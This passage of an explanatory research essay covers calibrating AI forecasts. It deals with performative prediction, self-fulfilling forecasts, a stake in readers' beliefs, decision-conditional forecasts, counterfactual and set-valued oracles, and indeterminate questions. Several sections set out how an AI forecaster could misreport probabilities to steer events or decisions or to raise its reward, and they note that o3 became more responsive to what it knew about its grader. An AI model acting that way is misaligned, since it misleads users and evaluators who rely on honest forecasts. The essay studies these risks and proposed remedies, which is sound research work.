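The best report is honest only if it is 50%, or if small changes to it don't affect the event. In the example, the slope $f'(p)$ is 0.4 and the report is 30 points above 50%, so the error is 0.4 × 30 = 12 points.

Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, under the Brier score, the error is at most the forecaster's maximum influence (the steepest slope of $f$) times the distance between its report and one that gives every outcome the same probability. A forecaster with little influence therefore can't gain by straying far from the truth. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated effects, the average error was 0.10, on a scale where the 12-point error above would be 0.17.

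For yes-or-no events, a designer who knows the forecast's maximum influence on the outcome can choose a scoring rule that makes the error as small as desired. One such rule makes the penalty for a small misreport at probability $p$ grow in proportion to $e^{kp}$, which limits the error to the influence divided by $k$. To keep the error within one percentage point when the influence is 0.4, $k$ has to be 40. The penalty for a small misreport is then almost 800 times as large near 67% as near 50%, so training with this rule would give a model little incentive to be accurate around 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that limits the error this tightly has a similar imbalance.

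Even this imperfect solution fails when there are three or more outcomes. For any given level of influence, no proper scoring rule can guarantee that the forecast's error will stay below a certain size. When influence is small, that size grows at least in proportion to the influence. Many important questions have more than two possible outcomes, such as which of five countries will first build a fusion power plant.

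### Forecasts that make themselves come true

An honest forecaster may also have to choose between several fixed points, forecasts that would each prove accurate if published. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who expect a run withdraw their money, so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove accurate. Under the Brier score, 10% and 90% do equally well and both do better than 60%, because they lead to more predictable outcomes. A system could therefore cause a run at almost any bank it chose and still have an excellent record.

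When forecasts influence events, a good calibration record is weaker evidence that the forecaster understood the world, because the forecasts may have caused the outcomes they predicted.

Calibrated forecasts can also be useless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that an algorithm can efficiently find calibrated forecasts however they affect outcomes, but also shows that these forecasts can be poor. In one example, announcing 50% or less makes the true probability one point higher than the forecast, and announcing more than 50% makes it one point lower, so no single forecast matches the probability it produces. But if a forecaster switches at random between 50% and a number just above it, the event happens about half the time, and the forecasts pass any test that treats nearly identical forecasts alike.

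This forecaster's expected loss is 0.25, the worst that any single announcement could produce in this example. Announcing 0% would have made the true probability 1% and the expected loss only 0.01. Perdomo concludes that good forecasts should steer events as well as match them. But the Brier score is a poor guide for steering, because announcing 100% would also have produced an expected loss of 0.01, even if the event were a bank run that people wanted to avoid.

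*Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested whether people change their behaviour to fit an AI's predictions. Participants could take only box B, or take both box B and box A, which held $1. They learned that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that box B held $3 if it had predicted they would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Since the contents could no longer change, taking both boxes always paid a dollar more. Yet 42–45% of participants in the largest study took only box B, compared with 15% when a random device had filled it.

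No AI made any predictions in these experiments. In the final study, 201 people played five rounds and saw the supposed prediction after each one. Half always saw "only box B", and the rest always saw "both boxes". The predictions' accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%, because people who kept seeing "both boxes" increasingly took both. Someone looking only at the results could have concluded that the AI was learning to predict people's choices.

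Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but ordinary learning could explain much of it. Box B was always empty for the group predicted to take both boxes, so anyone in that group who took only box B earned nothing. Learning explains the other group less well. Its members always found $3 in box B and would have earned another dollar by taking both boxes, but the share who took only box B stayed about the same. In hypothetical scenarios, predictions by human experts also changed people's choices, somewhat more than AI predictions did.

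### A stake in what readers believe

A forecaster can also benefit from what its readers believe without changing the event. Suppose a company trains an AI system to forecast floods accurately, but also rewards it when readers buy flood insurance. If the system believes a flood has probability $q$, announces $p$ and gains $kp$ from readers' reactions, its expected reward is

$$kp - (p-q)^2 - q(1-q),$$

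which is highest at

$$p = q + \frac{k}{2}.$$

With $k = 0.1$, a system that believes 30% does best by announcing 35%. It loses 0.0025 in accuracy and gains 0.005 from its readers. Unlike a performative forecaster, it gains nothing by making floods more or less predictable. It shifts its forecast by the same amount whatever it believes, except near 0% and 100%.

A designer who knew the size of the stake, $k$, could charge the system $kp$ to cancel the incentive, and a reader who knew it could subtract $k/2$ from the forecast. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts with an interest in the decision their forecast informs. But the size of the stake is often unknown and can vary from one question to the next.

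The problem is much worse on questions that nobody may ever check. If there is only a probability $m$ that someone will eventually score the forecast, the accuracy penalty counts for less and the best report becomes

$$p = q + \frac{k}{2m}.$$

Take a tiny stake of $k = 0.01$:

| Chance that someone scores the forecast | Distortion |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 5 points |
| 1% | 50 points |

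On checkable questions, the distortion would be half a point, too small for a calibration test to detect. The same system with the same stake could be 50 points off on a forecast for 2060. If it assigns no chance to the forecast ever being scored, even the smallest stake would push its report to the maximum. This assumes that the system distinguishes between the two kinds of question and responds to its rewards this precisely, which a trained model may not do.

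### Hedging

Forecasters who dislike risk may distort their reports even if they have no interest in what readers believe. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, show that on yes-or-no questions, risk-averse forecasters move their reports towards 50% because this makes their payment depend less on the outcome. With a logarithmic scoring rule and one level of risk aversion, a forecaster who believes the probability is 90% reports 75%.

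Other investments can push a report in either direction. Kadane and Winkler (1988), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, show that reported probabilities can depend on any stake an expert has in the event, not only on the payment for the forecast. Suppose an economist thinks a recession has a 50% chance. She will have $20,000 of other wealth if it happens and $40,000 if it doesn't, and a Brier-type rule pays her up to $10,000 for accuracy. A high forecast works as insurance, because it pays most in a recession, when she needs the money most. If the value of an extra dollar to her is inversely proportional to her wealth, she maximises her expected benefit when

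$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{\text{wealth without a recession}}{\text{wealth in a recession}},$$

where $r$ is her report and both amounts include her payment for the forecast. The solution is about 62%.

When a forecaster benefits from what readers believe, paying it more for accuracy makes that benefit relatively less important. But higher pay can also make a risk-averse forecaster hedge more, so it can't solve both problems by itself. Hedging is probably a smaller concern for AI systems than for people, because training that maximises the average score gives a model no reason to prefer a steady score to a variable one.

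### Forecasts that guide a choice

A forecaster can avoid undermining its own forecast by making it conditional on how people respond. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example about Covid-19. Policymakers order social distancing if the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and an outbreak happens exactly when they don't. Any forecast above 50% therefore prevents the outbreak, and any other forecast allows it, so no single number can be right. The forecaster can instead correctly give a 100% chance of an outbreak without distancing and a 0% chance with it.

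Making a forecast conditional on people's response works if the forecast affects the outcome only through that response. For example, if a forecast conditional on a stay-at-home order also frightens people into staying home without one, it has to cover that response too. Even then, conditional forecasts create a new incentive to lie, because people can observe only the outcome of the action they choose. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) notes that, for this reason, ordinary proper scoring rules don't produce truthful reports.

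Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm gave a simple example in 2010 of how a forecaster can gain by lying. Suppose policy A has a 50% chance of success and policy B a 25% chance, and a government adopts whichever has the higher forecast. In Boeken and colleagues' version, which uses the Brier score, an honest forecaster leads the government to adopt A and expects a loss of 0.25. A forecaster that announces 20% for A and 25% for B leads it to adopt B and expects a loss of 0.1875. Over many such decisions, the dishonest forecaster's predictions for the adopted policies would be perfectly calibrated, because it would lie only about policies that were never tried.

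Othman and Sandholm proved that changing the scoring rule can't solve this for a single forecaster, as long as the decision maker always picks the option with the best forecast and the rule treats all outcomes alike. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes two ways around this result. The first, which Yiling Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011, is for the decision maker to choose at random, giving every action some chance. Dividing each score by the probability of choosing that action then makes the forecasts for all the actions count equally, so a forecaster that understates A by 30 percentage points lowers its expected score by $0.3^2 = 0.09$, with no offsetting gain. But the government has to be willing to sometimes adopt the policy that looks worse. If it does so only once in a thousand decisions, it has to multiply the penalty in that case by 1,000, and training a model on such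 rare penalties takes a great deal of data.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed in 2020 that the decision maker pay the forecaster in proportion to how good the result is. The forecaster then benefits most from the best policy, but the decision maker has to put a value on every possible result, and the forecaster has no particular reason to give accurate probabilities. To encourage accuracy, Boeken and colleagues add a small bonus for it. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference in payment between any two policies, so that the forecaster never gains by steering the decision maker to a worse but more predictable one.

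They also propose removing the variance from the forecaster's loss, leaving only the squared inaccuracy. In the 60% example, the honest report would then have a loss of zero and the 80% report a loss of 0.0144. An evaluator needs at least two outcomes under the same forecast and action to estimate the variance. An app that forecasts traffic every day can provide them, but a forecast about 2060 will have only one outcome.

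### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's own solution is to use at least two forecasters and score each one relative to the others. Steering the government to a more predictable policy then improves everyone's accuracy equally, so nobody gains an advantage. The government takes the most favourable forecast for each policy and adopts the policy that looks best. Here is what happens to two forecasters when A has a 50% chance of success and B has 25%:

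| What the forecasters do | Policy adopted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One says 20% for A; the other is honest | A | The liar loses by 0.09 |
| One says 60% for B; the other is honest | B | The liar loses by 0.12 |
| Both say 20% for A and are honest about B | B | They tie, but either could win by 0.09 by being honest |

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium (where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report), the government adopts the best policy and the forecasts for that policy are honest. The government doesn't have to put a value on each result, and it never has to choose a policy that looks worse. In Hudson's toy-environment experiments, models trained to compete didn't learn to manipulate the choice of policy, and competition removed manipulation that models had already learned.

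The main proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Real models can share a mistake, and if two competing models both wrongly believe that A has a 20% chance, they tie and neither has a reason to correct it. So competition removes a motive for lying but doesn't make shared beliefs accurate. Someone also has to observe how the chosen policy turned out, which may take decades.

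### Forecasts for a world where nobody reads them

Another approach is to score a forecast only when it had no chance to influence anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, call a system scored this way a counterfactual oracle. With some small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic process later scores it against what happened. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. Its best strategy is therefore to give the probability that would be right if nobody read its answer.

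People often want a warning to change the outcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that a forecast of a danger should ideally prevent it. The paper also describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the world model the system uses for planning, so no real answers have to be hidden.

In other cases, the oracle answers the wrong question. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies whose investors and customers read the predictions. A company that would have made a profit of 6 without a prediction makes

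$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$$

when the oracle predicts 6. The network's error fell to zero for predictions that nobody read, but stayed high for those that people did read. The fixed point for this company is 10.5, far from both numbers.

The method still needs ground truth. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that the answers people read are only as good as the scoring of the answers they don't read. For example, an oracle can give useful advice on whether a treatment works only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against putting an erased question to a second oracle, because the first might predict the effects of the second one's answer. Keeping erased questions from other oracles would be hard with many competing AI forecasters.

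### Answering with a set of probabilities

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that once people have read an answer, they are no longer in the world where nobody read it. He considers a forecast's influence acceptable because people consult forecasters to act on what they learn. But he worries that a system could choose among several self-fulfilling answers to suit a hidden goal, such as a preference for a more predictable world.

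His example is a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer, and announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that number come true. Instead of choosing one, the oracle reports a set of probabilities $C$ that reproduces itself:

$$C = \{\, f(C') : C' \subseteq C \,\}.$$

Here $f(C')$ is the chance of success if people act on $C'$, which can be any part of the set or none of it. The set must contain every probability that could result from acting on part of it, and no others. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists, so a fixed rule determines the answer and the oracle has no choice to make.

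The smallest set can be awkward to use. If the forecaster gives no answer, the start-up has a 40% chance of success. Announcing 40% would discourage people and lower the chance to about 31%, and repeating the calculation with each new figure brings it down towards 10%. The final set runs from 10% to about 26%, with some isolated values up to 40%. It leaves out 80% and 90%, although announcing either would have made it true. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling answer runs from 10% to 90%, which is too wide to help an investor much.

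The oracle must also predict how people would react to announcements it never makes. Heitzig acknowledges that only the actual announcement has an outcome to learn from, so people can't directly check the other predictions. He suggests using the method to choose between self-fulfilling answers in Scientist AI, a proposed system that would estimate probabilities without having goals.

### Would a trained model behave this way?

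The theorems describe a forecaster that accounts for its own influence when it chooses a report. Ordinary training doesn't directly reward this, because a model's answers can't change the past events it learns from.

Even when a developer publishes a model's forecasts and keeps retraining it on the results, the forecasts tend towards honesty. If the model in the 60% example starts by announcing 80%, the event happens 68% of the time, so the retrained model announces 68%. The next two forecasts are 63.2% and 61.3%, approaching 60%. Oesterheld and colleagues show that repeated retraining leads to a fixed point under suitable conditions, because each round treats the latest results as given. The fixed point can depend on the starting forecast. In the bank-run example, a model that starts at 55% ends up near 10%, and one that starts at 65% ends up near 90%, a difference that matters to depositors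 even though nobody intended either result.

Hudson lists several ways a model could still come to exploit its influence. It might learn to plan, and choose the forecast it expects to score best. It might learn to seek good scores while training on historical data, then continue to do so after its release, when its forecasts can affect events. Developers might also use training methods that don't rely on gradients, or keep whichever models score best, and competition between companies could have the same effect. Reinforcement learning on live, published forecasts would also be risky, because a model could learn by trial and error that a forecast of 80% scores better than one of 60%.

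Selection by score alone would be slow in this example because the 80% report improves the expected loss by only 0.008, while chance moves individual scores by much more. Two competing models would each need to make about 5,500 independent forecasts before the expected difference in their scores was twice its standard error. A model that can work out its influence on the outcome doesn't need this much experience. There is also some reason to worry that models will aim for high scores, since late versions of OpenAI's o3 were much more responsive than early ones to what they had learned about their grader.

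Hudson's experiments used a toy environment, and Naito and Shirado studied people's reactions to predictions that no AI had made, so neither shows how a deployed language model would behave. Researchers could test such a model in a simulated market where other AI agents read its forecasts and trade. They could measure $f(p)$ directly by replaying the market with different announced forecasts. They could then select events like the one in the 60% example, where the honest answer is the same whether or not anyone reads it. In some runs they would tell the model that the traders will see its forecast, and in others that nobody will. An honest forecaster would give about 60% both times. If the model gave 60% in private and 80% in public, it would be using its forecasts to change the outcome.

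## What could confidence mean where there may be no fact of the matter?

Even an honest forecaster with nothing to gain needs a question that has an answer. Nobody will ever find out whether Julius Caesar was thinking about money at noon on 1 March 44 BC, but presumably he either was or wasn't, so 10% confidence that he was could be sensible or foolish. But if Joe has a good salary, a small flat and some savings, someone who knew every detail of his finances might still not know whether to call him rich. If no fact makes either answer correct, the question is indeterminate, and it is unclear what 10% confidence in "Joe is rich" would mean.

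### Hidden facts and missing facts

The philosopher Hartry Field argues that science depends on the difference between a question nobody can check and a question with no answer. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000), he gives the example of events deep inside a black hole. Physical theory may imply that nobody could ever learn certain details of these events, but it is natural to think that something happens there. The physicists Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein agreed that no measurement could show whether two distant events were absolutely simultaneous, but Lorentz thought there was still a fact about this and Einstein thought there wasn't.

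A question can also seem precise until a later theory shows that it isn't. Before Newton, people didn't distinguish mass from weight. A rock on the Moon can have more mass but less weight than a rock on Earth, and the way those people used "heavier" doesn't determine which rock it applies to. Similarly, if work changes enough by 2060, today's definition of a job may no longer determine what counts as one, and a forecast of that year's unemployment rate would then have no single correct answer.

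Philosophers disagree about whether many other questions have a fact of the matter. One is whether a fair coin that nobody tossed yesterday would have landed heads if someone had tossed it. Nothing that happened yesterday seems to settle this, whereas a coin that someone tossed down a drain does have one side facing up. MacFarlane reports in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe* that Stephen Schiffer thinks it is indeterminate even whether someone else would have shot John F. Kennedy if Lee Harvey Oswald hadn't. Questions about what would have happened if a government had chosen a different policy have the same form.

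The standard axioms of mathematics imply that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, but leave open how many more. On one view, the concept of a set is precise, so there is a correct answer that people will probably never know. Field finds it more plausible that the concept is too loose to settle the matter, so mathematicians could adopt any of a wide range of answers without error. MacFarlane (2020), in *Vagueness and Communication*, cites a similar doubt by the logician Solomon Feferman. But a statement the axioms can't settle isn't necessarily indeterminate. If the axioms are consistent, they can't prove their own consistency, yet most mathematicians would say there is a fact about whether they lead to a contradiction.

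Schiffer holds the more radical view that no moral claim is determinately true, so it is indeterminate even whether torturing children for fun is permissible. Moral realists think that at least some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. Perhaps only some moral questions lack answers, and Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* examines how people should decide in such cases.

A forecast can be indeterminate because of its wording. Suppose a model predicts whether the US will be "at war" on 1 January 2060. It gives a 2% chance that Congress will have declared war and a 30% chance that US troops will be in combat. If the question leaves open which of these counts, and troops are fighting without a declaration, the outcome may be indeterminate even though everyone knows what happened. A forecast that the US rate of colds will have halved by 2040 could have an outcome that is both hidden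 and indeterminate, because nobody routinely counts colds and "cold" has no sharp definition.

Some philosophers go further and think that most claims about the future are indeterminate today. *Aristotelian indeterminacy and the open future* describes a standard interpretation of Aristotle on which such claims are not yet true or false. This wouldn't prevent calibration tests, because the claims would eventually become true or false, but questions that stay indeterminate would be a problem for those tests.

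### How confident should anyone be in an indeterminate claim?

Timothy Williamson defends epistemicism, the view that apparently indeterminate questions have hidden answers. He argues that Joe is either rich or not. If he is, then it is a fact that he is rich, and if he isn't, then it is a fact that he isn't. Either way there is a fact, even if nobody can know it. On this view, an exact sum of money must separate the rich from everyone else, and ordinary probabilities apply to Joe just as they do to Caesar.

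Field calls this position "beyond belief". It treats the question about Joe like the one about the black hole, although in Joe's case people may already have every fact that could matter. He proposes instead that confidence in a claim is the probability that the claim is determinately true. Suppose someone who knows little about Sam thinks there is a 30% chance that he is clearly rich, a 20% chance that he clearly isn't, and a 50% chance that he is a borderline case. Their confidence should then be 30% in "Sam is rich" and 20% in "Sam isn't rich". If $q_0$ is the probability that a claim $A$ is indeterminate, then

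$$Q(A) + Q(\text{not } A) = 1 - q_0.$$

They should still be 100% confident that Sam either is or isn't rich, so Field keeps ordinary logic and gives up only a law of probability. His proposal explains why speculating about borderline cases seems pointless. A mathematician whose confidence in a statement and its opposite adds to 100% will wonder which is true and look for evidence, while one who gives both 0% will think each possibility is worth developing.

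The main objection is that 0% confidence is often absurd. Many theories class the sentence "If I roll a fair die, it will land even" as indeterminate, but 50% seems like the right confidence. Santorio and Williams also point out in *Indeterminacy and Triviality* (2022) that someone who thinks the future is open isn't certain that they will miss this afternoon's train.

Santorio and Williams show, however, that it is hard to avoid Field's answer, which is that someone who is sure a claim is indeterminate must give it 0%. Suppose that anyone certain of a claim must also be certain that it is determinately true. Learning the claim would then make a person certain that it was determinately true. By the usual rules for learning, their earlier confidence that it was determinately true must have been at least as high as their earlier confidence in the claim itself. Someone who is sure that the claim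 is indeterminate has 0% confidence that it is determinately true, so they must also give the claim 0%. Santorio and Williams reject this conclusion as a general rule and suggest that the usual rules for learning may need to change.

Schiffer distinguishes two kinds of partial belief: the uncertainty of not knowing how a coin landed, and the feeling of being pulled toward both answers when asked whether a borderline shiny coin is shiny. Suppose coin A is borderline shiny and coin B is borderline old, and someone half-believes that A is shiny and half-believes that B is old. If the two claims are unrelated, ordinary probability gives a 25% chance that both are true. Schiffer thinks it is reasonable to half-believe that both are true, because the person isn't guessing at two hidden facts.

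MacFarlane finds this distinction promising but objects that Schiffer's rules give strange results. Suppose Tek is slightly taller than Tim, and someone believes to degree 0.5 that Tek is tall and to degree 0.4 that Tim is. Under the rules, "Tek isn't tall" also gets a degree of 0.5, and a claim of the form "A and B" gets the lower of the degrees for A and B. The person should therefore believe "Tim is tall and Tek isn't" to degree 0.4, as strongly as "both are tall", even though Tim is shorter. In another example, four degrees of belief that should add up to 1 add up to 0.97. Schiffer later replaced the lower degree with the average. MacFarlane notes in *Reply to Schiffer* that someone who believes A to degree 0.8 and B to degree 0.2 would then believe "A and B" to degree 0.5, much more strongly than B alone.

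*Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (Williams, 2014) represents a person's attitude to an indeterminate claim by a set of probabilities, one for each acceptable way of making the claim precise. For a known borderline case, the set usually contains 0% and 100%. But suppose "hails" could mean either heads or tails, and nothing settles which. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing hails on either reading, so a single probability can be right even when the claim is indeterminate.

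His main example is a machine that changes people so much that it is indeterminate whether Alpha, who goes in, is the same person as Omega, who comes out. Alpha cares only about himself. He can invest his money, which will make Omega rich, or refuse and spend it on a party. The table shows how good each choice is for Alpha. In the third row, Alpha takes a small payment to delay, then picks one of the other two options at random.

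| Choice | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha isn't Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Refuse | 10 | −90 |
| Delay for a small payment | 56 | −94 |

If survival were a chance event with even odds, Alpha could average the columns and would invest, but here he has no probabilities to use. Williams allows any choice that is best on at least one reading, and proposes that Alpha pick between such choices at random, with chances that reflect how many readings favour each. Adam Elga objected that this rules out delaying, because an immediate choice is better on either reading. Yet delaying looks obviously sensible, since Alpha would keep both options and get paid. Williams replies that Alpha could decide now what he will do after the delay, but accepts that this doesn't solve the problem in general.

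A language model that followed Williams's rule would give different answers when a user repeated an indeterminate question. An evaluator who measures confidence by agreement among samples could mistake this variation for uncertainty about a hidden fact.

*Paradox and Belief* (Caie, 2011) argues that when a claim is indeterminate, belief in it should be indeterminate too. Caie uses sentences such as "You don't believe that this sentence is true". Suppose you always know what you believe. If you don't believe the sentence, you can see that it is true, so you ought to believe it. If you do believe it, you can see that it is false. Rejecting both the sentence and its opposite doesn't help, because rejecting the sentence means not believing it, which makes it true. Caie concludes that anyone who gives up classical logic to deal with such paradoxes should accept that it can be indeterminate whether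 a rational person believes the sentence.

Caie's view is hard to apply to reported confidence, because a model either prints "40%" or doesn't, so its report is determinate even if its belief isn't. The view also seems to require more and more kinds of mental state, since it can be indeterminate whether a claim is indeterminate.

Apart from Caie's, the views give different predictions for the two coins:

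| View | Coin A is shiny | Coin A isn't shiny | A is shiny and B is old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williamson | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Field | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Schiffer | Half-belief | Half-belief | Half-belief |
| Williams | 0% or 100%, depending on the reading | The reverse | 0% or 100%, depending on the reading |

The first row is for a person who has no reason to favour either answer, and Field's row is for a person who is sure that both coins are borderline cases.

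### What happens to the tests

A calibration test counts how many answers are right, so it can't be used on answers that are neither right nor wrong. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to each of 100 answers, of which 64 are true, 16 are false and 20 are indeterminate. If the evaluator leaves out the indeterminate answers, 80% of the rest are right and the model looks perfectly calibrated. If the indeterminate answers count as wrong, the model's accuracy is 64%, and if they earn half a point each, it is 74%. More data wouldn't show which figure to use. If Williamson is right, every answer is true or false and the model has a true calibration score, but nobody can find out what it is.

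Checks that compare a claim with its opposite normally require the two probabilities to add up to 100%, but Field allows a lower total. Someone who gives 30% to "Sam is rich" and 20% to "Sam isn't rich" would fail such a check badly without making a mistake by his standards. He still counts a total above 100% as an error, so the check can expose a human simulator whose judge accepts claims too readily. On his view, a claim also still can't deserve more confidence than anything it implies.

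Field's theory also provides a replacement check, which is that a person's confidence in a claim and in its opposite should add up to their confidence that the question has a determinate answer. An evaluator could ask a model for all three figures in separate sessions. If the model gave 30%, 20% and 95%, its answers would be inconsistent on both Field's view and the ordinary one.

Betting arguments for coherence depend on how bets are settled. Here are the fair prices of tickets that pay $1 if Sam is rich, or $1 if he isn't, for someone with the beliefs described earlier:

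| If Sam is a borderline case | "Rich" ticket | "Not rich" ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither ticket pays | $0.30 | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| The organiser refunds both tickets | $0.60 | $0.40 | $1.00 |
| Both tickets pay half | $0.55 | $0.45 | $1.00 |

Field's figures are the fair prices under the first rule. A bettor who buys both tickets for a total of $0.50 gains $0.50 if Sam is clearly rich or clearly not, but loses $0.50 if he is a borderline case. Since the bettor can lose, this isn't a Dutch book. If nobody can ever settle the bet, nobody gains or loses money, so the threat of losing money gives no reason to be coherent.

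The same is true of a bet on Caesar's thoughts, but there is another reason to keep probabilities about his thoughts coherent. Moving contradictory probabilities to the nearest coherent set lowers their total squared error, even if nobody ever learns the answer. This can fail for a borderline claim, because an evaluator might count both the claim and its opposite as untrue. Changing the probabilities from 50% for the claim and 30% for its opposite to 60% and 40% would then raise the error from 0.34 to 0.52. It is therefore reasonable to demand coherence on questions with hidden answers, but on indeterminate questions the case for it depends on a disputed theory.

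### Replacing truth with something people can measure

Evaluators can still score a model on an indeterminate question by substituting something else for the truth, but this changes the question. For example, if 60% of ethicists would say yes to "Is it wrong to farm octopuses for food?", evaluators could score the model's confidence against that figure.

An evaluator could ask a panel of nine ethicists, chosen at random, and treat the majority's verdict as the correct answer. The model's task would then be to forecast a vote. The chance that at least five of the nine say yes is

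$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{9-k} \approx 73\%.$$

With 99 ethicists, the chance that a majority says yes rises to about 98%. A well-calibrated model should become much more confident as the panel grows, even though no one has learned anything about octopuses or ethics. A user who saw only "98%" could easily take it to mean that octopus farming is almost certainly wrong.

The evaluator could instead score the model on how well it estimates the share of ethicists who think octopus farming is wrong. If that share is 60%, the correct answer is 60%, but this is not the probability that those ethicists are right. The share might be 35% among the general public, or 80% among ethicists in fifty years. A model can estimate all three shares accurately without taking a position on whether octopus farming is wrong.

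A third substitute is what people would conclude if they had all the relevant facts and plenty of time to reflect on and debate them. This comes closer to what many people want from a moral adviser, because it allows that current opinion may be mistaken. But the evaluator has to decide who would do the reflecting and when they would stop, and people who heard the arguments in a different order might reach a different conclusion. A model might give an 80% chance that people would condemn octopus farming, a 10% chance that they would accept it, and a 10% chance that they would never agree. Nobody can check these figures, because the reflection will never take place. This question is therefore also about what would have happened, and Schiffer would probably call it indeterminate too.

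Substitutes work best when the user's decision really depends on them. A company that wants to know whether a panel will approve its product needs a forecast of the panel's vote. The same applies to the forecast about war in 2060 if an official will rule on the outcome. With a 25% chance that the official requires a declaration of war and a 75% chance that combat is enough, the probability of a "yes" ruling is

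$$0.25 \times 2\% + 0.75 \times 30\% = 23\%.$$

If nobody is going to choose a reading, there is no reason to use those weights. The model should report 2% and 30% separately, along with what each one means.

### Language models on ambiguous and contested questions

Language models often fail to signal that a question is ambiguous. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that they can pick one interpretation arbitrarily and answer with apparent confidence. For example, "Who won the championship in 2024?" could refer to hundreds of competitions. A model that always assumes the question is about football may give the same answer twenty times, so agreement among samples would be high despite the ambiguity. Token probabilities can miss the ambiguity too. In some models, stated confidence was a better indicator of it, even when the models weren't told to look for it.

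*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure ambiguity from a question's plausible interpretations, before the model answers. Variation among answers is a poor substitute because it also reflects what the model knows. A model may give several answers to a clear question because it is guessing. Two interpretations may also happen to have the same answer, which would hide the ambiguity.

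Information about ambiguity can also make other confidence measures more useful. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that this information helps predict errors from uncertainty scores. The method needs training questions labelled as ambiguous or clear. People can often provide these labels without knowing the answers, so this part of the method could be tested directly on unverifiable questions.

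But ambiguity differs from vagueness. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) gives models a typical definition of ambiguity: a sentence is ambiguous if it has more than one distinct plausible interpretation without extra context. A follow-up question, such as which championship the user means, can usually resolve this. Asking what the user means by "rich" may not settle whether Joe is rich, because he could be a borderline case under the user's definition too.

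On contested questions, how well a model's confidence reflects human disagreement depends on the model and the task. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) studied a low-cost system for moderating online comments. The system's confidence had almost no correlation with how much human raters disagreed (−0.04), and it was often most confident about sarcastic or coded comments that divided them. Splitting the decision into simpler questions and measuring the spread of the answers gave a correlation of 0.60.

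In *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), three small models graded educational assessments and stated their confidence. All three were less confident where human graders had disagreed, but not by much:

| Model | Confidence when graders agreed | Confidence when graders disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 91% | 83% |
| GPT Nano | 82% | 77% |
| Gemini Lite | 99% | 98% |

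A user who saw 98% from Gemini Lite would not know that human graders were split. But disagreement doesn't prove that a question has no correct answer. One grader may have been careless, or the answer may have been hard to judge but still definitely right or wrong. People can also agree about a question that has no correct answer, for example because they share a culture.

An even split between options suits the unknowable questions used by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, such as the colour of a kiosk, where one option is correct and the model doesn't know which. On an indeterminate question, an even split would wrongly suggest that one of the options is correct, so it isn't a sign that the model has recognised the question as indeterminate.

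Researchers could test whether models make this distinction by mixing questions like the one about Caesar with questions like the one about Joe. For each question, they would ask for the model's confidence in its answer and, separately, the probability that a correct answer exists. The second figure should be high for Caesar. Philosophers disagree about what it should be for Joe, but a model that gave the same figure for every question would not help users tell whether a correct answer is unknown or doesn't exist.
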